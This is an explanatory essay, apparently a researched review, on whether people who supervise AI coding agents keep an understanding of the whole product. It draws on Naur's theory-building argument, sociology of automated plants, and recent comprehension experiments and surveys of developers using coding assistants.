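# Whether overseeing AI-produced work preserves workers' understanding of the whole product

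## What an overseer does and what there is to understand

In oversight of AI-produced work, an AI system writes the code, text or analysis, and a person, the overseer, directs, checks, approves or corrects the work. Most recent research concerns software, where coding agents (AI systems that independently read files, edit them and run tools over many steps) now do much of the writing for some developers. The worry is about how well the overseer understands the whole product, including what the parts do, how they fit together, why they were made that way and how they can fail. This worry predates coding agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise automated industrial plants in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

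*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course taught by Storey, a software researcher at the University of Victoria. Teams in the course shipped features at the pace that generative AI allows. By week eight, this team had stalled. Simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. Storey found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, and they had not written the reasons down. This is one teacher's account of one team, and student projects were failing at that stage long before AI. Still, the team had been delivering working features until then.

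### Forms of oversight

An overseer can approve each step as the agent proposes it. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, did this by default, stopping before a command until the user approved it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the end of that default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026; an automated classifier now allows or blocks each action instead. The company argues that users approved 97% of the prompts, many of them probably by reflex. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, and the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which is more telling, since people seem to have views about strategy that they don't have about shell commands. Anthropic's *Trustworthy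 agents in practice* describes the feature that produces these plans, Plan Mode, in which the agent sets out everything it intends to do and the user edits or approves the plan before anything happens.

An overseer may review the work only after it is finished. The vehicle-autonomy company Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic lists, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers find finished pull requests (bundles of proposed changes) in the morning. Review can range from reading every file to a single click. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small browser game, half of them with an agent that edited their code. The seven agent users who accepted changes file by file later answered 78% of the questions about their own code correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by typing the next prompt.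 The groups were small, and the students who accepted changes file by file had known more web programming to begin with, so the gap can't be attributed to reviewing.

In monitoring, the overseer watches the agent work and steps in only when something looks wrong. Engineers of industrial systems call this supervisory control. Claude Code users seem to move towards it with practice. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises a study by Anthropic, reports that experienced users switch to automatic approval but interrupt more often, and that the longest sessions run past forty minutes. How much the overseer can see also depends on the product. Anthropic acknowledges that when an agent hands parts of a task to other agents working in parallel, the user no longer has a single thread of actions to follow.

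### Process, product and reasons

Suppose an agent puts a queue between an online shop and the company that processes its payments. The overseer may have process knowledge, such as knowing that the agent first tried direct calls, which failed under load, and then wrote the queue. Or the overseer may know how the product itself works, including that the queue tries each payment five times and then writes the failure to a log. A third kind of knowledge is the reason for the queue, such as a limit that the payment company sets on calls per minute. Someone who reads the code closely can work out that there are five attempts, but the code may not mention the limit. Someone who watched the entire session can still be wrong about what happens after the fifth failure.

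Reasons are where the best-known argument on the subject puts its weight. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, held that the main thing programmers produce is a "theory" in their own heads, with the program text and its documentation as secondary products. The Danish computer scientist took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can

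- say what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, and where the program handles any relevant piece of the world;
- say why each part is as it is;
- answer a demand for change with a modification that fits the design.

Most of Naur's argument depends on what it takes to change a program. There are usually many correct ways to add a feature, but only some suit the program's existing structure. To pick one of those, a programmer has to see that the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur thought nobody could write down rules for recognizing that resemblance, just as nobody could for the resemblance between human faces, so one team could not pass the theory to another in writing.

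The main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. Group A wrote the compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. B had annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from A. Even so, in several major cases B overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A spotted the problems at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible under their additions but no longer useful.

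This case is thin support for Naur's conclusion that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", since it shows only that good documentation was not enough for one motivated group. It is also directly relevant to oversight, because group A reviewed B's proposals for the extension rather than writing it. They caught the bad proposals instantly, which is about as well as anyone can hope to oversee anything. They could do this because they had built the original, so the case doesn't show how well people who have only ever reviewed would do.

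Naur called a program dead once the team that holds its theory has dissolved. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Storey's students nearly reached this point while their whole team was still together.

*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) defends the view that well-composed prose alongside the code can convey the theory. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, goes further and treats code as knowledge that needs no knower, because a machine can run it and check whether it still holds. One of the examples is a simplified radiotherapy program that stores the measured output of a treatment machine as a constant. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the computed dose is off by 2% or more. That knowledge outlasts its author,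 but the example gives no reason for the 2% tolerance, and an overseer who must decide whether to loosen it needs one. A comment could supply the reason, but somebody would still have to read and understand it. Even if Monperrus is right that knowledge can exist in code without a knower, it doesn't follow that the overseer has that knowledge.

### How researchers measure understanding

Balepur and colleagues tested recall, the plainest measure of understanding, by taking the code away after the building task and asking students which functions and page elements it contained, or which of two logically equivalent snippets was theirs. They also tested reasoning by asking what a given snippet was for and how the page would change if someone altered it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) left the code on the screen and gave participants two to three minutes for four questions, on maintenance,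 summary, mental execution and structure, so answering depended less on memory.

Explanation is more demanding. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) interviewed ten experienced developers who had used the assistant GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar application of roughly 67,000 lines. For each task, a developer could earn up to 3 points for explaining the process and up to 4 for explaining the solution. Three language models graded the answers by majority vote, comparing the explanation of the solution with the code the developer had committed. This comparison matters because a fluent account of how such features generally work can be wrong about the feature in question.

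Planted faults test whether an overseer catches a problem. In a controlled study that Anthropic reports, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with one for a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused it. Testers who approved the command may have misunderstood it or never read it, and the refusal rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

Modification comes closest to what Naur had in mind. Balepur and colleagues gave students twenty minutes to add a new winning condition, coloured symbols and a reset button to their game without the agent. Students who had scored well on comprehension did better, as did those whose first version had been more complete. Good code from an agent can therefore hide a weak understanding of it. The strictest test would allow no AI help at all, but these students kept a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets,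 because the researchers thought a complete ban would be too hard to enforce.

Passing tests is a poor substitute for any of these, because automated tests check the program, not the person's understanding. One developer observed by Qiao and colleagues passed 112 of 136 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding, and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another passed 31 tests and scored 10. The other eight were in the upper half on both measures or the lower half on both, so test results gave some indication of understanding, but a sample of ten is too small to show how common the mismatches are. In a larger sample of students, Balepur and colleagues predicted comprehension from background knowledge and the tool used. Adding accuracy on the building task raised the share of variance explained only from 40% to 42%. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that people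 working on existing code with Copilot finished faster and passed more tests, but showed no detectable gain in comprehension.

Workers' ratings of their own understanding probably carry some information about a group. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), around half the participants rated their understanding of generated code and of their own code the same, yet in the 33 interviews afterwards everyone agreed that they generally understand generated code less well. The two answers may not conflict, since a few participants thought the tasks too small for a difference to show. Students in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues judged themselves fairly well. Those with the agent reported weaker understanding, and self-ratings correlated with the scores. But Storey cites work by Shaw and Nave in which people who adopted AI answers with minimal scrutiny grew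 more confident even when the AI was wrong. Self-ratings therefore look least reliable for overseers who have stopped checking, the group whose understanding one would most want to know about.

### Teams and debt

All these measures concern one person, and no one person understands the whole of a large system. Storey accepts this, and says the team needs to share enough understanding to change the system safely and to know who knows what. She describes three ways a software project can deteriorate. Technical debt is in the code, where shortcuts make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is in people, as the team's shared understanding erodes faster than they renew it. Intent debt is in documents and other records, when nobody has written down the goals, constraints and reasons or kept them current.

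The debts make one another worse. A newcomer who finds no record of the reasons forms a wrong idea of how the system works, and then makes a bad change to the code. Storey thinks AI may well reduce technical debt, since it can tidy code and write tests, while the other two grow. If so, clean code is no evidence that anyone understands it. She looks for signs that understanding is missing: changes with surprising results, parts of the system that developers avoid touching, newcomers who take long to settle in despite the documentation, and a project that depends on one or two people. She offers the debts as a way of thinking about projects and doesn't measure how fast any of them grows.

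*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, including Storey, 2026) defines cognitive debt a little differently, as the accumulated gap between a person's or team's understanding of the software and the understanding their current or future work requires. Under this definition, a team that never understood a prototype has no cognitive debt if it will throw the prototype away next week, and a developer's ignorance of one component is harmless while a colleague can explain it. The paper reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and finds many accounts of developers who could not explain code they had merged. Passing tests hid the gap until a change or an incident exposed it. People who write about a problem are not a representative sample of those who have it, so the paper rightly does not report frequencies.

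The standard is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody knows what next year's faults will require of the team. Part of the debt therefore can't be measured until that work arrives. Naur makes a similar point about dead programs.

### Two expectations

People who accept all of this still expect opposite effects from oversight. Some expect it to help workers understand the whole product, because writing code ties a person to one function at a time, while an overseer who specifies, compares and approves has time to think about how the parts fit and what the product is for. Four of the ten developers whom Qiao and colleagues observed fit this description. They spent about a quarter of the session watching the agent and 1.5% of it reading code. On average, they passed 104.5 tests and scored 10.8 out of 14 for understanding.

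Others think that people come to understand the whole product by working on its parts, and that an overseer who no longer makes any parts will gradually lose that understanding. Storey argues that the effort of writing even messy code leaves the writer with at least a partial mental model, and that a developer who accepts the same code from an AI may never form one.

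## Whether supervising machines gives workers a view of the whole

If overseers see more of the product than its makers did, as some hope, that would address an old complaint about the division of labour. Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop where one man drew out the wire, another straightened it and a third cut it. Ten men working this way could make more than 48,000 pins a day, far more than they could have made separately. But later in the book Smith warned that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations seldom has to think and eventually loses the habit.

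In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that an independent craftsman had to understand his whole trade, if only on a small scale. Once a workshop divides the labour, that understanding is needed only in the workshop as a whole, and the owner's side does the planning. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, extended the argument in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He held that managers separate the planning of work from carrying it out, and keep the planning for themselves. A machinist used to work out from a drawing how to cut a piece of metal. With a numerically controlled machine tool, somebody in an office writes the program, and the machinist loads the metal and watches. Braverman expected automation to continue this deskilling, in which workers lose skills because machines take over the work that kept them in practice.

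In *Back to Work*, Knight (1980) welcomed Braverman's book but thought Braverman sometimes tailored facts to fit his theory. On automation, Braverman relied mainly on one researcher, James Bright, although many others had studied the subject, and he wrote little about how workers experienced their jobs.

The overseer of an AI agent also differs from Braverman's machinist. The overseer gives up execution but, at least nominally, keeps conception, the planning that Braverman thought managers were taking away from workers. This supports the hopeful view, but it assumes that people can still plan a kind of work well once they have stopped doing it. Naur's account of how programmers come to understand a program gives some reason to doubt that.

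### Operators in process plants

Ten years before Braverman, the American sociologist Blauner (1964) predicted in *Alienation and freedom* that automation would give workers back their view of the whole. Blauner, who had worked in factories himself, compared printers, textile workers, car workers and chemical operators, and based the hopeful part of his argument on the chemical operators. In a continuous-process plant, equipment transforms liquids and gases as they flow through pipes and vessels day and night. Operators read instruments, adjust settings and look for trouble rather than making individual parts. Each crew is responsible for a whole stretch of the process, and because a fault in one unit soon upsets the next, the crew has a practical reason to learn how the units connect.

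According to Clavey's *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, Blauner divided alienation into several conditions and paired each with a freedom that automation could restore. One condition is meaninglessness, in which a worker can't see how their job relates to the rest of the product. Its opposite is a sense of purpose. Blauner expected meaninglessness to be low in craft work, high on the assembly line and low again in automated plants.

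Blauner had limited data to support his theory. According to *Alienation And Factory Workers*, Hausknecht's 1965 review of the book, Blauner reanalysed a 1947 survey of job attitudes by the Roper polling organisation and added case studies of particular industries. Hausknecht thought Blauner handled this "tricky data" well but was too enthusiastic about automation, given that he relied on one automated case and that large parts of industry could never use that kind of technology. He also thought Blauner came close to treating alienation as another word for low job satisfaction. This objection is more damaging for the question of understanding. Completing a whole piece of work, which psychologists call task identity, can motivate people, but people can also be content in a plant they understand badly.

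Shepard's 1968 doctoral thesis, *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role*, provided a better test. It compared 92 operators who monitored an oil refinery with 96 assemblers and 117 maintenance craftsmen from a car plant. Workers rated from 1 to 7 how well they felt they knew how their own job connected with other people's jobs and the organisation as a whole. Shepard added up the ratings and divided the workers into two groups as near the median as possible. The group that reported knowing less included 73% of the assemblers, 42% of the craftsmen and 34% of the refinery monitors. Because the dividing line was set near the median, these figures compare the three kinds of worker but don't show how much anybody knew.

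The pattern matches Blauner's prediction. The gap between monitors and assemblers is too large to be chance, but the eight-point gap between monitors and craftsmen could easily be due to chance. The monitors felt about as well informed as the craftsmen but considerably less in control of their work. Of the monitors, 43% scored high on powerlessness, compared with 19% of the craftsmen and 93% of the assemblers.

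It's less clear that the technology produced the difference. Nine in ten assemblers were 35 or younger, while two-thirds of the monitors were over 35. Among the younger workers, craftsmen reported a better view of the whole than monitors did, by 14 percentage points. Among workers with higher family incomes, the three groups no longer differed significantly, but only about nine assemblers were in that bracket, so this check had little statistical power. Job security also differed between the industries. In the 1947 survey, as Shepard reports it, 29% of car workers expected a layoff within six months, compared with 2% of oil and chemical workers. Someone who expects to spend decades in a plant has the time and a motive to learn how it works. The refinery company was also unusual, since its founder refused to have organisation charts and favoured short lines of authority until his death in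 1966.

All of this evidence is self-reported. Shepard asked workers whether they felt they knew how their jobs fitted together, but nobody tested whether they could trace a fault or predict what would happen if a pump stopped.

### The same machines in different organisations

The British sociologists Theo Nichols and Huw Beynon studied how work was divided in an automated chemical works for *Living with Capitalism* (1977). Besides the control-room operators, they found many men doing heavy manual work, such as bagging and loading fertiliser. Automation covered the chemical reaction but not the warehouse work. A study that treats the control-room operator as the typical worker in such a plant therefore misrepresents the workforce and leaves out what view the manual workers have of the whole.

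Duncan Gallie's *In Search of the New Working Class* (1978) compared BP oil refineries in Britain and France that used roughly the same technology. British workers largely accepted the way management ran the refinery, while French workers felt more distant from management and objected more to its authority. If Blauner were right that continuous-process technology integrated workers into the firm, the two countries should have looked much alike. Gallie traced the difference to how managers in each country made decisions and how the unions dealt with them. He studied attitudes and industrial relations rather than how well either group understood refining, but his findings undercut the idea that the type of machine alone determines what supervising it is like.

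Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School came closest to the question of understanding. For *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she spent time in pulp and paper mills that were moving their operators from the shop floor to computerised control rooms. She distinguished between two things the same technology can do. It can automate work by doing what a person's body used to do, and it can "informate" work, a word she coined for producing information about the work while carrying it out. When a computer opens a valve, it can record when the valve opened, how much flowed through and what happened to the temperature afterwards. Much of this had never been recorded before.

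The operators lost knowledge that they had found hard to put into words. They had stood next to the pulp and judged it by its feel, smell and colour. In the control room they worked from numbers, and some doubted that the numbers matched what was happening outside. Zuboff called the old knowledge action-centred because people acquired and used it by acting on the material. The new work required what she called intellective skill, the ability to reason from symbols about a process one can't see, which takes some theory of how the process works.

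Workers at screens could gain the view of the whole that Blauner had promised. They can follow a change through several stages, where a worker standing at one vat knows only that vat, and they can check a hunch against the record. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, cite Zuboff's account of a paper mill where production workers came to control more than the single functions they had handled before and took over some of the managers' tasks. They also cite her for the opposite effect. Computer systems have built-in assumptions about the right way to work, and when formal rules replace discretion, workers have fewer chances to use what they know.

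Which of these a mill got depended a good deal on its managers. They could teach operators the theory behind the numbers or only which button to press at which reading. They could share the data or keep it to themselves, and let operators act on what they found or insist on making the decisions higher up. Many managers hesitated to share knowledge and decisions because their own authority rested partly on knowing more than the people below them. In Zuboff's account, a screen gives operators the chance to understand the process, but they still need training and permission to take that chance.

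A coding agent also leaves a record, in its plans, its logs and its lists of changed lines. By Zuboff's standard, it informates programming at least as thoroughly as sensors informated a mill. But the operators Blauner and Zuboff studied supervised a process that somebody else had designed and that mostly stayed the same. A pulp mill keeps much the same layout for years, so an operator who learns a little every shift ends up knowing a lot. An agent can change the design of the program itself several times in a week, so what the developer supervising it learned on Monday may no longer be true on Friday.

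### Wider jobs with AI

Today's version of Blauner's hope is that AI lets one person work across more of a product. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), a study of the company's own staff, provides the most detailed evidence from inside a single company. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

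On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with it would not have been done otherwise. Part of that was work outside their specialism, and employees described themselves as becoming more "full-stack", meaning able to work on every layer of an application, from the database to the screen. One backend engineer built a complex user interface by going back and forth with Claude. When the surprised designers asked whether the engineer had made it, the engineer replied, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it."

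The transcripts are consistent with this. The security team used Claude Code mostly to understand code, often code it didn't know, and non-technical employees used it to fix network problems and analyse data. Some engineers said they now thought more about the end product and its users. Among respondents, 42% used Claude every day to explain existing code, the second most common daily use after debugging. Someone who would never have opened a colleague's database code may now get a decent explanation of it in a minute, which is probably the best argument that AI widens understanding as well as output.

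Other respondents described what they had stopped learning. One said that a person who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help with the fix, but is "building a model of how the system works" in the process. Claude goes straight to the problem, so much of that reading no longer happens. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could answer colleagues' questions about such tools from memory. This engineer now asked the AI how to use a new tool, and had to ask it before answering colleagues' questions.

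Anthropic calls this problem the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may deteriorate when Claude does the coding. One engineer worried less about losing the ability to work independently than about losing the ability to use AI safely on important tasks. A security engineer described a solution Claude had proposed that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a talented junior might suggest, and said only someone with experience would have seen the problem. But another respondent admitted to losing skills and didn't mind, because the skills could come back if needed, and another said that testing ideas faster had sped up learning.

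More than half the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, and some spent extra time working out code they hadn't written. So in the summer of 2025, most of them were not simply accepting everything the AI produced. But people intervened less over time. Between February and August, the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human intervention rose from about 10 to 21 per transcript, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Engineers told the interviewers that they kept high-level design for themselves, yet the share of transcripts that involved design or planning rose from 1% to 10% over the same period. These are shares of use, not amounts of work, and a person can plan with an AI without handing the planning over. Still, if overseers are supposed to keep conception for themselves, the division between their work and the AI's was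 already changing.

Nobody tested what the engineers in the study understood. About half the survey responses came from people who answered a post on an internal messaging channel, and the interviewees were the first 53 to respond, so enthusiasts and people with strong opinions are probably overrepresented. The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents work for the company that sells Claude. That should make them readier to praise the product than to criticise it, so their complaints about lost learning deserve somewhat more weight than their praise.

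Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's business school, studied a company in which they had no such stake, an American technology firm with about 200 employees who had broad access to generative AI. Ye described the research, then unfinished, in a 2026 interview with Laura Counts. Over eight months, Ye regularly sat in on work and meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews in different departments, asking people to describe their tasks and what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before.

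People had begun taking on work that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have tried, often without being asked. In Ye's words, the scope of what counted as "my job" widened. In the moment, people described momentum and being able to do more, but looking back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier and more stretched. People also kept several tasks going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

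This supports the claim that AI widens jobs, and it comes from observation as well as from what people said about themselves. But the evidence is from one company, and the researchers studied how intense the work was, not how well workers understood it. If anything, their findings suggest why a wider job could leave people knowing less about each part of it. Someone who takes on three more kinds of task in the same week, and fills the pauses with prompts, has less time to learn how any of them works.

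### Scope and grasp

A person's scope is the range of parts whose production they can direct. Their grasp of a part is how much of its theory, in Naur's sense, they hold. The backend engineer at Anthropic certainly gained scope. The study doesn't report enough to tell whether they also gained grasp, such as whether they could explain why the interface stores a form in one place and not another, or could repair it without Claude.

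Supervising a wider range of work can help workers understand the whole product. Many software faults arise where parts meet, and a developer who has directed work on both the interface and the database has at least seen what passes between them. Specialists who work only on their own layer can miss this, even if they know that layer well. Narrow experts of the past did not necessarily understand the whole product either, and Marx and Braverman complained that most workers didn't.

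The range of work people take on with AI tends to grow fastest where they know least, because AI adds most there to what they could do alone. One Anthropic employee used Claude for tasks where "I have low context", provided that the task also seemed simple. That condition is sensible, but judging that a task is simple takes some knowledge of the area, and so does noticing that the result is wrong. Other engineers at the company therefore preferred to use Claude in areas they knew, where they could check its output, giving up some of the extra range to keep their understanding of the work.

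Wider scope may also change who knows what within a team. One Anthropic employee sent 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude, including many that would once have gone to colleagues. If the backend engineer builds the interface without the designers, the work goes faster, but the designers may never learn how the interface behaves, and the engineer may never hear why the designers would have built it differently. About half the people interviewed said collaboration in their team hadn't changed, so this is a possibility, not a general finding.

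Several of Anthropic's engineers made a good reply in defense of the wider job. They pointed out that programmers have stopped dealing with details of the machine before. Programmers once wrote instructions for particular processors and managed memory by hand, then changed to languages that handle both for them. One engineer conceded that most of them lost a deep understanding of memory, but they could build much larger programs. On this view, the details of code are the next layer that most people can safely forget, and an overseer who understands the product's features and users understands what matters.

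The comparison between agents and compilers holds only as far as the agent is dependable. A programmer doesn't have to think about memory because a compiler translates code by fixed rules that experts have tested for many years, and compiler faults are rare enough to ignore. An agent given the same request twice may write two programs that make different assumptions about what should happen when a payment fails. The request often doesn't mention failed payments, so the agent decides how the product handles them, and an overseer who looks only at features won't know that it made a decision.

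## What people learn by making a product and by reviewing one

A programmer who writes an online shop's payment code by hand has to decide what happens when a payment fails. The shop could retry the payment, hold the order or cancel it, and the programmer has to consider each option at least briefly before choosing one. If the first version sometimes charges a customer twice, somebody has to work out why and fix it, and that person will probably remember the reason the next time they work on the code. A reviewer sees only the finished version, with its retries and its check for duplicate charges. The code doesn't show which options the programmer rejected, or that an earlier version charged people twice.

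Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a much simpler case of learning by making, called the generation effect, in which people remember material better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. In experiments that Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf published in 1978, participants either read pairs of words such as "rapid" and "fast", or saw "rapid" with the letter f and had to supply the second word. People later remembered more of the words they had supplied. These experiments only tested memory for single words, though, and someone can remember every line of a program without understanding why the lines are there.

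*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites three psychology experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 participants, on what people lose when they hand mental work to a tool. People who offloaded more did better on the immediate task but worse on an unexpected memory test. When the researchers warned participants about the test but made them offload anyway, the memory loss almost disappeared. So reviewers may learn little partly because they have no reason to learn, and not only because they didn't make the product. An employer could give them a reason to learn without giving up the speed of AI, though this might not work for something as complicated as software.

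### Finding faults in written, prompted and unseen code

*The Comprehension Gap*, by the software researchers Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig, compares how well people understand code they have just written with how well they understand code they have just prompted an AI to write. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each of the three small Java tasks called for a single method, a named block of code that does one job. One method removed the last line break from a piece of text, another turned a percentage into a grade, and the third calculated an invoice. Each participant wrote one method unaided, produced another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the remaining task. The researchers varied which task went with which way of working, and in what order, so that an easy task would not favour any one of them.

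Participants thought the study was about code quality and speed, so they had no reason to study their code harder than usual. The researchers tested every submission and sent back any that failed. They then planted four faults in each method the participant had produced, and five in a ready-made solution to the task the participant had only read about. A fault might be a number off by one, a reversed condition or a plus sign changed to a minus. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code, without AI or other tools.

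| | Self-written | Written with the assistant | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | none |
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault, raw average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per fault, modelled | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Finds put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not reported |
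| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The modelled times account for differences between participants, tasks and order, and give less weight to a few very slow searches. The difference between each pair of the three ways of working was statistically significant, though barely so for self-written and assisted code (p = 0.043).

Participants clearly understood their own code best, but they understood assisted code almost as well in some respects, and much better than unseen code. Working with the assistant closed about five-sixths of the gap in modelled times between unseen code and their own, and about three-fifths of the gap in the share of faults found. So prompting for code, judging it and fitting it in taught them a good deal.

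Some of that, however, may have been knowledge of the task rather than of the code. Participants had spent about a quarter of an hour working out what the invoice method should do, and they would have learned much of that however they produced the code. An overseer who opens a finished pull request, having read only the request behind it, is more like a participant reviewing the unseen method. In that method, participants missed a third of the faults, and one in eight of the places they marked as faulty was correct.

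Memory seems to explain the authors' advantage. Judging by the markings, participants found 124 of 140 planted faults in their own code and 112 of 140 in the assisted code. If the average shares in the table hold for the totals, they remembered about 74 of the faults in their own code and worked out about 50, while in the assisted code they remembered about 38 and worked out about 74. This doesn't mean that authors reason less well about their own code, since someone who remembers that a line had "greater than" in it doesn't need to work out whether "less than" is right. Oertel and colleagues accept that they may have measured recall more than comprehension, but point out that participants who rated their understanding higher also found faults faster. Each extra point on the five-point rating was associated with about 20% less time per fault.

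Remembering the code helps an overseer, but participants looked for the faults in the same session they wrote it, and a programmer who comes back after six months will have forgotten many of the details. Programmers may remember the reasons for a design longer than the exact wording of the code, which would make knowing those reasons a more lasting benefit of writing it, but the experiment didn't test whether participants remembered them.

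Five participants in the study thought the errors they had made while programming helped them later because, as one put it, "then you knew what to look out for." Two others said they understand code mainly by writing it and going back over it, which they do much less with an AI. These are the participants' own theories about how they learn, and the study had no condition in which people wrote code without making errors.

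Participants who took more of their final code from the assistant, or copied more of the task description into their prompts, were also slower to find faults, and those who did both were slower still. Oddly, people who rated themselves as more skilled with such tools were slower too. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and a person who is already lost will tend to paste more, so the pasting may be a symptom of poor understanding as well as a cause. Still, the findings make it harder to believe that people simply get better at learning from AI output as they use it more.

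Participants didn't use the time they saved to do more checking. Of the 35, 25 ran the assisted program before handing it in, and 26 ran the one they wrote themselves. Twenty-seven ran the supplied tests on the assisted program, and 25 did so on the other. Ten people said they had looked at the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and left the rest to "my future self".

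The assistant was also fairly weak. For privacy reasons, the researchers ran an open model, Qwen3-32B, on their own machine, with its slower reasoning mode switched off. It failed the grading task on the first try in all ten trial runs. Participants therefore had code to repair, and repairing code is a form of making it. With a stronger model, they would have less to repair and perhaps less to learn from, although Oertel and colleagues note that its code might be closer to what people expect and therefore easier to follow.

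### When an agent edits the files

In the browser-game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, 54 students built a version of noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited the files directly. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write the game or adapt the examples by hand. Nobody told the students that they would be asked about the code afterwards.

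The two groups differed most in recognising their own code. Asked which of two equivalent snippets was theirs, students who had used a chatbot were right 96.0% of the time and those who had used an agent 59.3%, where guessing would give 50%. This gap is not worrying by itself, because an overseer rarely needs to know which of two equivalent loops a program contains, just as an editor rarely needs to remember whether a writer used "although" or "though".

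The questions about what a piece of code was for, such as keeping the displayed board consistent with the stored one, matter more, because an overseer who can't tell what a function is for will have trouble judging a change to it. Chatbot users got 86.0% of these right and agent users 63.0%, a large difference for a small game that the students had finished minutes earlier.

The groups did about equally well on questions about how the game would behave if a certain piece of code changed, with agent users getting 74.1% right and chatbot users 75.0%. The researchers suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how the website behaves even though they don't learn its code. The second explanation would support those who expect overseers to keep a good view of the product. But in a typical question, students saw a snippet and had to say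 what would happen if the name of one page element in it changed. A student who knew how web pages work in general could answer that without having seen the program.

For the later changes to the game, everyone had only the chatbot. Agent users began these changes with better code, as their first versions met more of the requirements. Balepur and colleagues estimated that using the agent raised scores on the later changes by about 18 percentage points through the better starting code and lowered them by about 20 through weaker comprehension, so the groups ended up with similar scores. The estimate allows for how much web programming students knew beforehand, but not for everything else that could affect both comprehension and later performance, such as how much a student cared about the exercise.

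Students' self-ratings matched their scores fairly well. Each additional point on the five-point scale for "I understand how my code works" was associated with a score about 12 percentage points higher on the comprehension questions. The ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in those scores, and students' confidence that they could add features accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how well they later did so. Some of this reflects the difference between the groups, since agent users both rated themselves lower and scored lower. They still preferred the agent for new tasks, even though they knew they understood less. One student rarely reviewed the agent's edits despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run".

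As in the experiment with the chat assistant, comprehension was related to the kind of prompts people wrote. About 79% of the prompts to the agent copied the requirements. The nine students who at least once restated a requirement in terms of the code, for example by naming the page element that should show the score, averaged 74% on the comprehension questions. The 25 who copied requirements averaged 65%. The two groups overlapped and had known about the same amount beforehand. To restate a requirement, a student has to decide how the program should meet it, so students can still do this part of making a product when the agent writes the code. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%. Six students are too few to show that explanations are useless, but the result gives no reason to think that asking for one is enough to understand the code.

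Agent users also finished sooner, and chatbot users learned more about their code partly because they spent longer with it. An overseer who spent the saved time reading the code closely might catch up, but neither experiment tested this, because no group had to use that time for study. The results show how much people learn when they direct an AI and stop once the work seems finished, which is a realistic way to work but not the only one.

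### Studies that found no overall difference

Two smaller studies compared people working with and without AI on larger programs and found no clear difference in average comprehension. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, 15 graduate students added features to an existing sports application of 3,818 lines, with half an hour for each feature. They scored 52% on questions about the application after working without GitHub Copilot and 48% after working with it. Eight did worse with Copilot and seven did better. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they had already spent half an hour in the code when they began using it. That experience should have raised their Copilot scores, and may have hidden a loss of comprehension from using Copilot.

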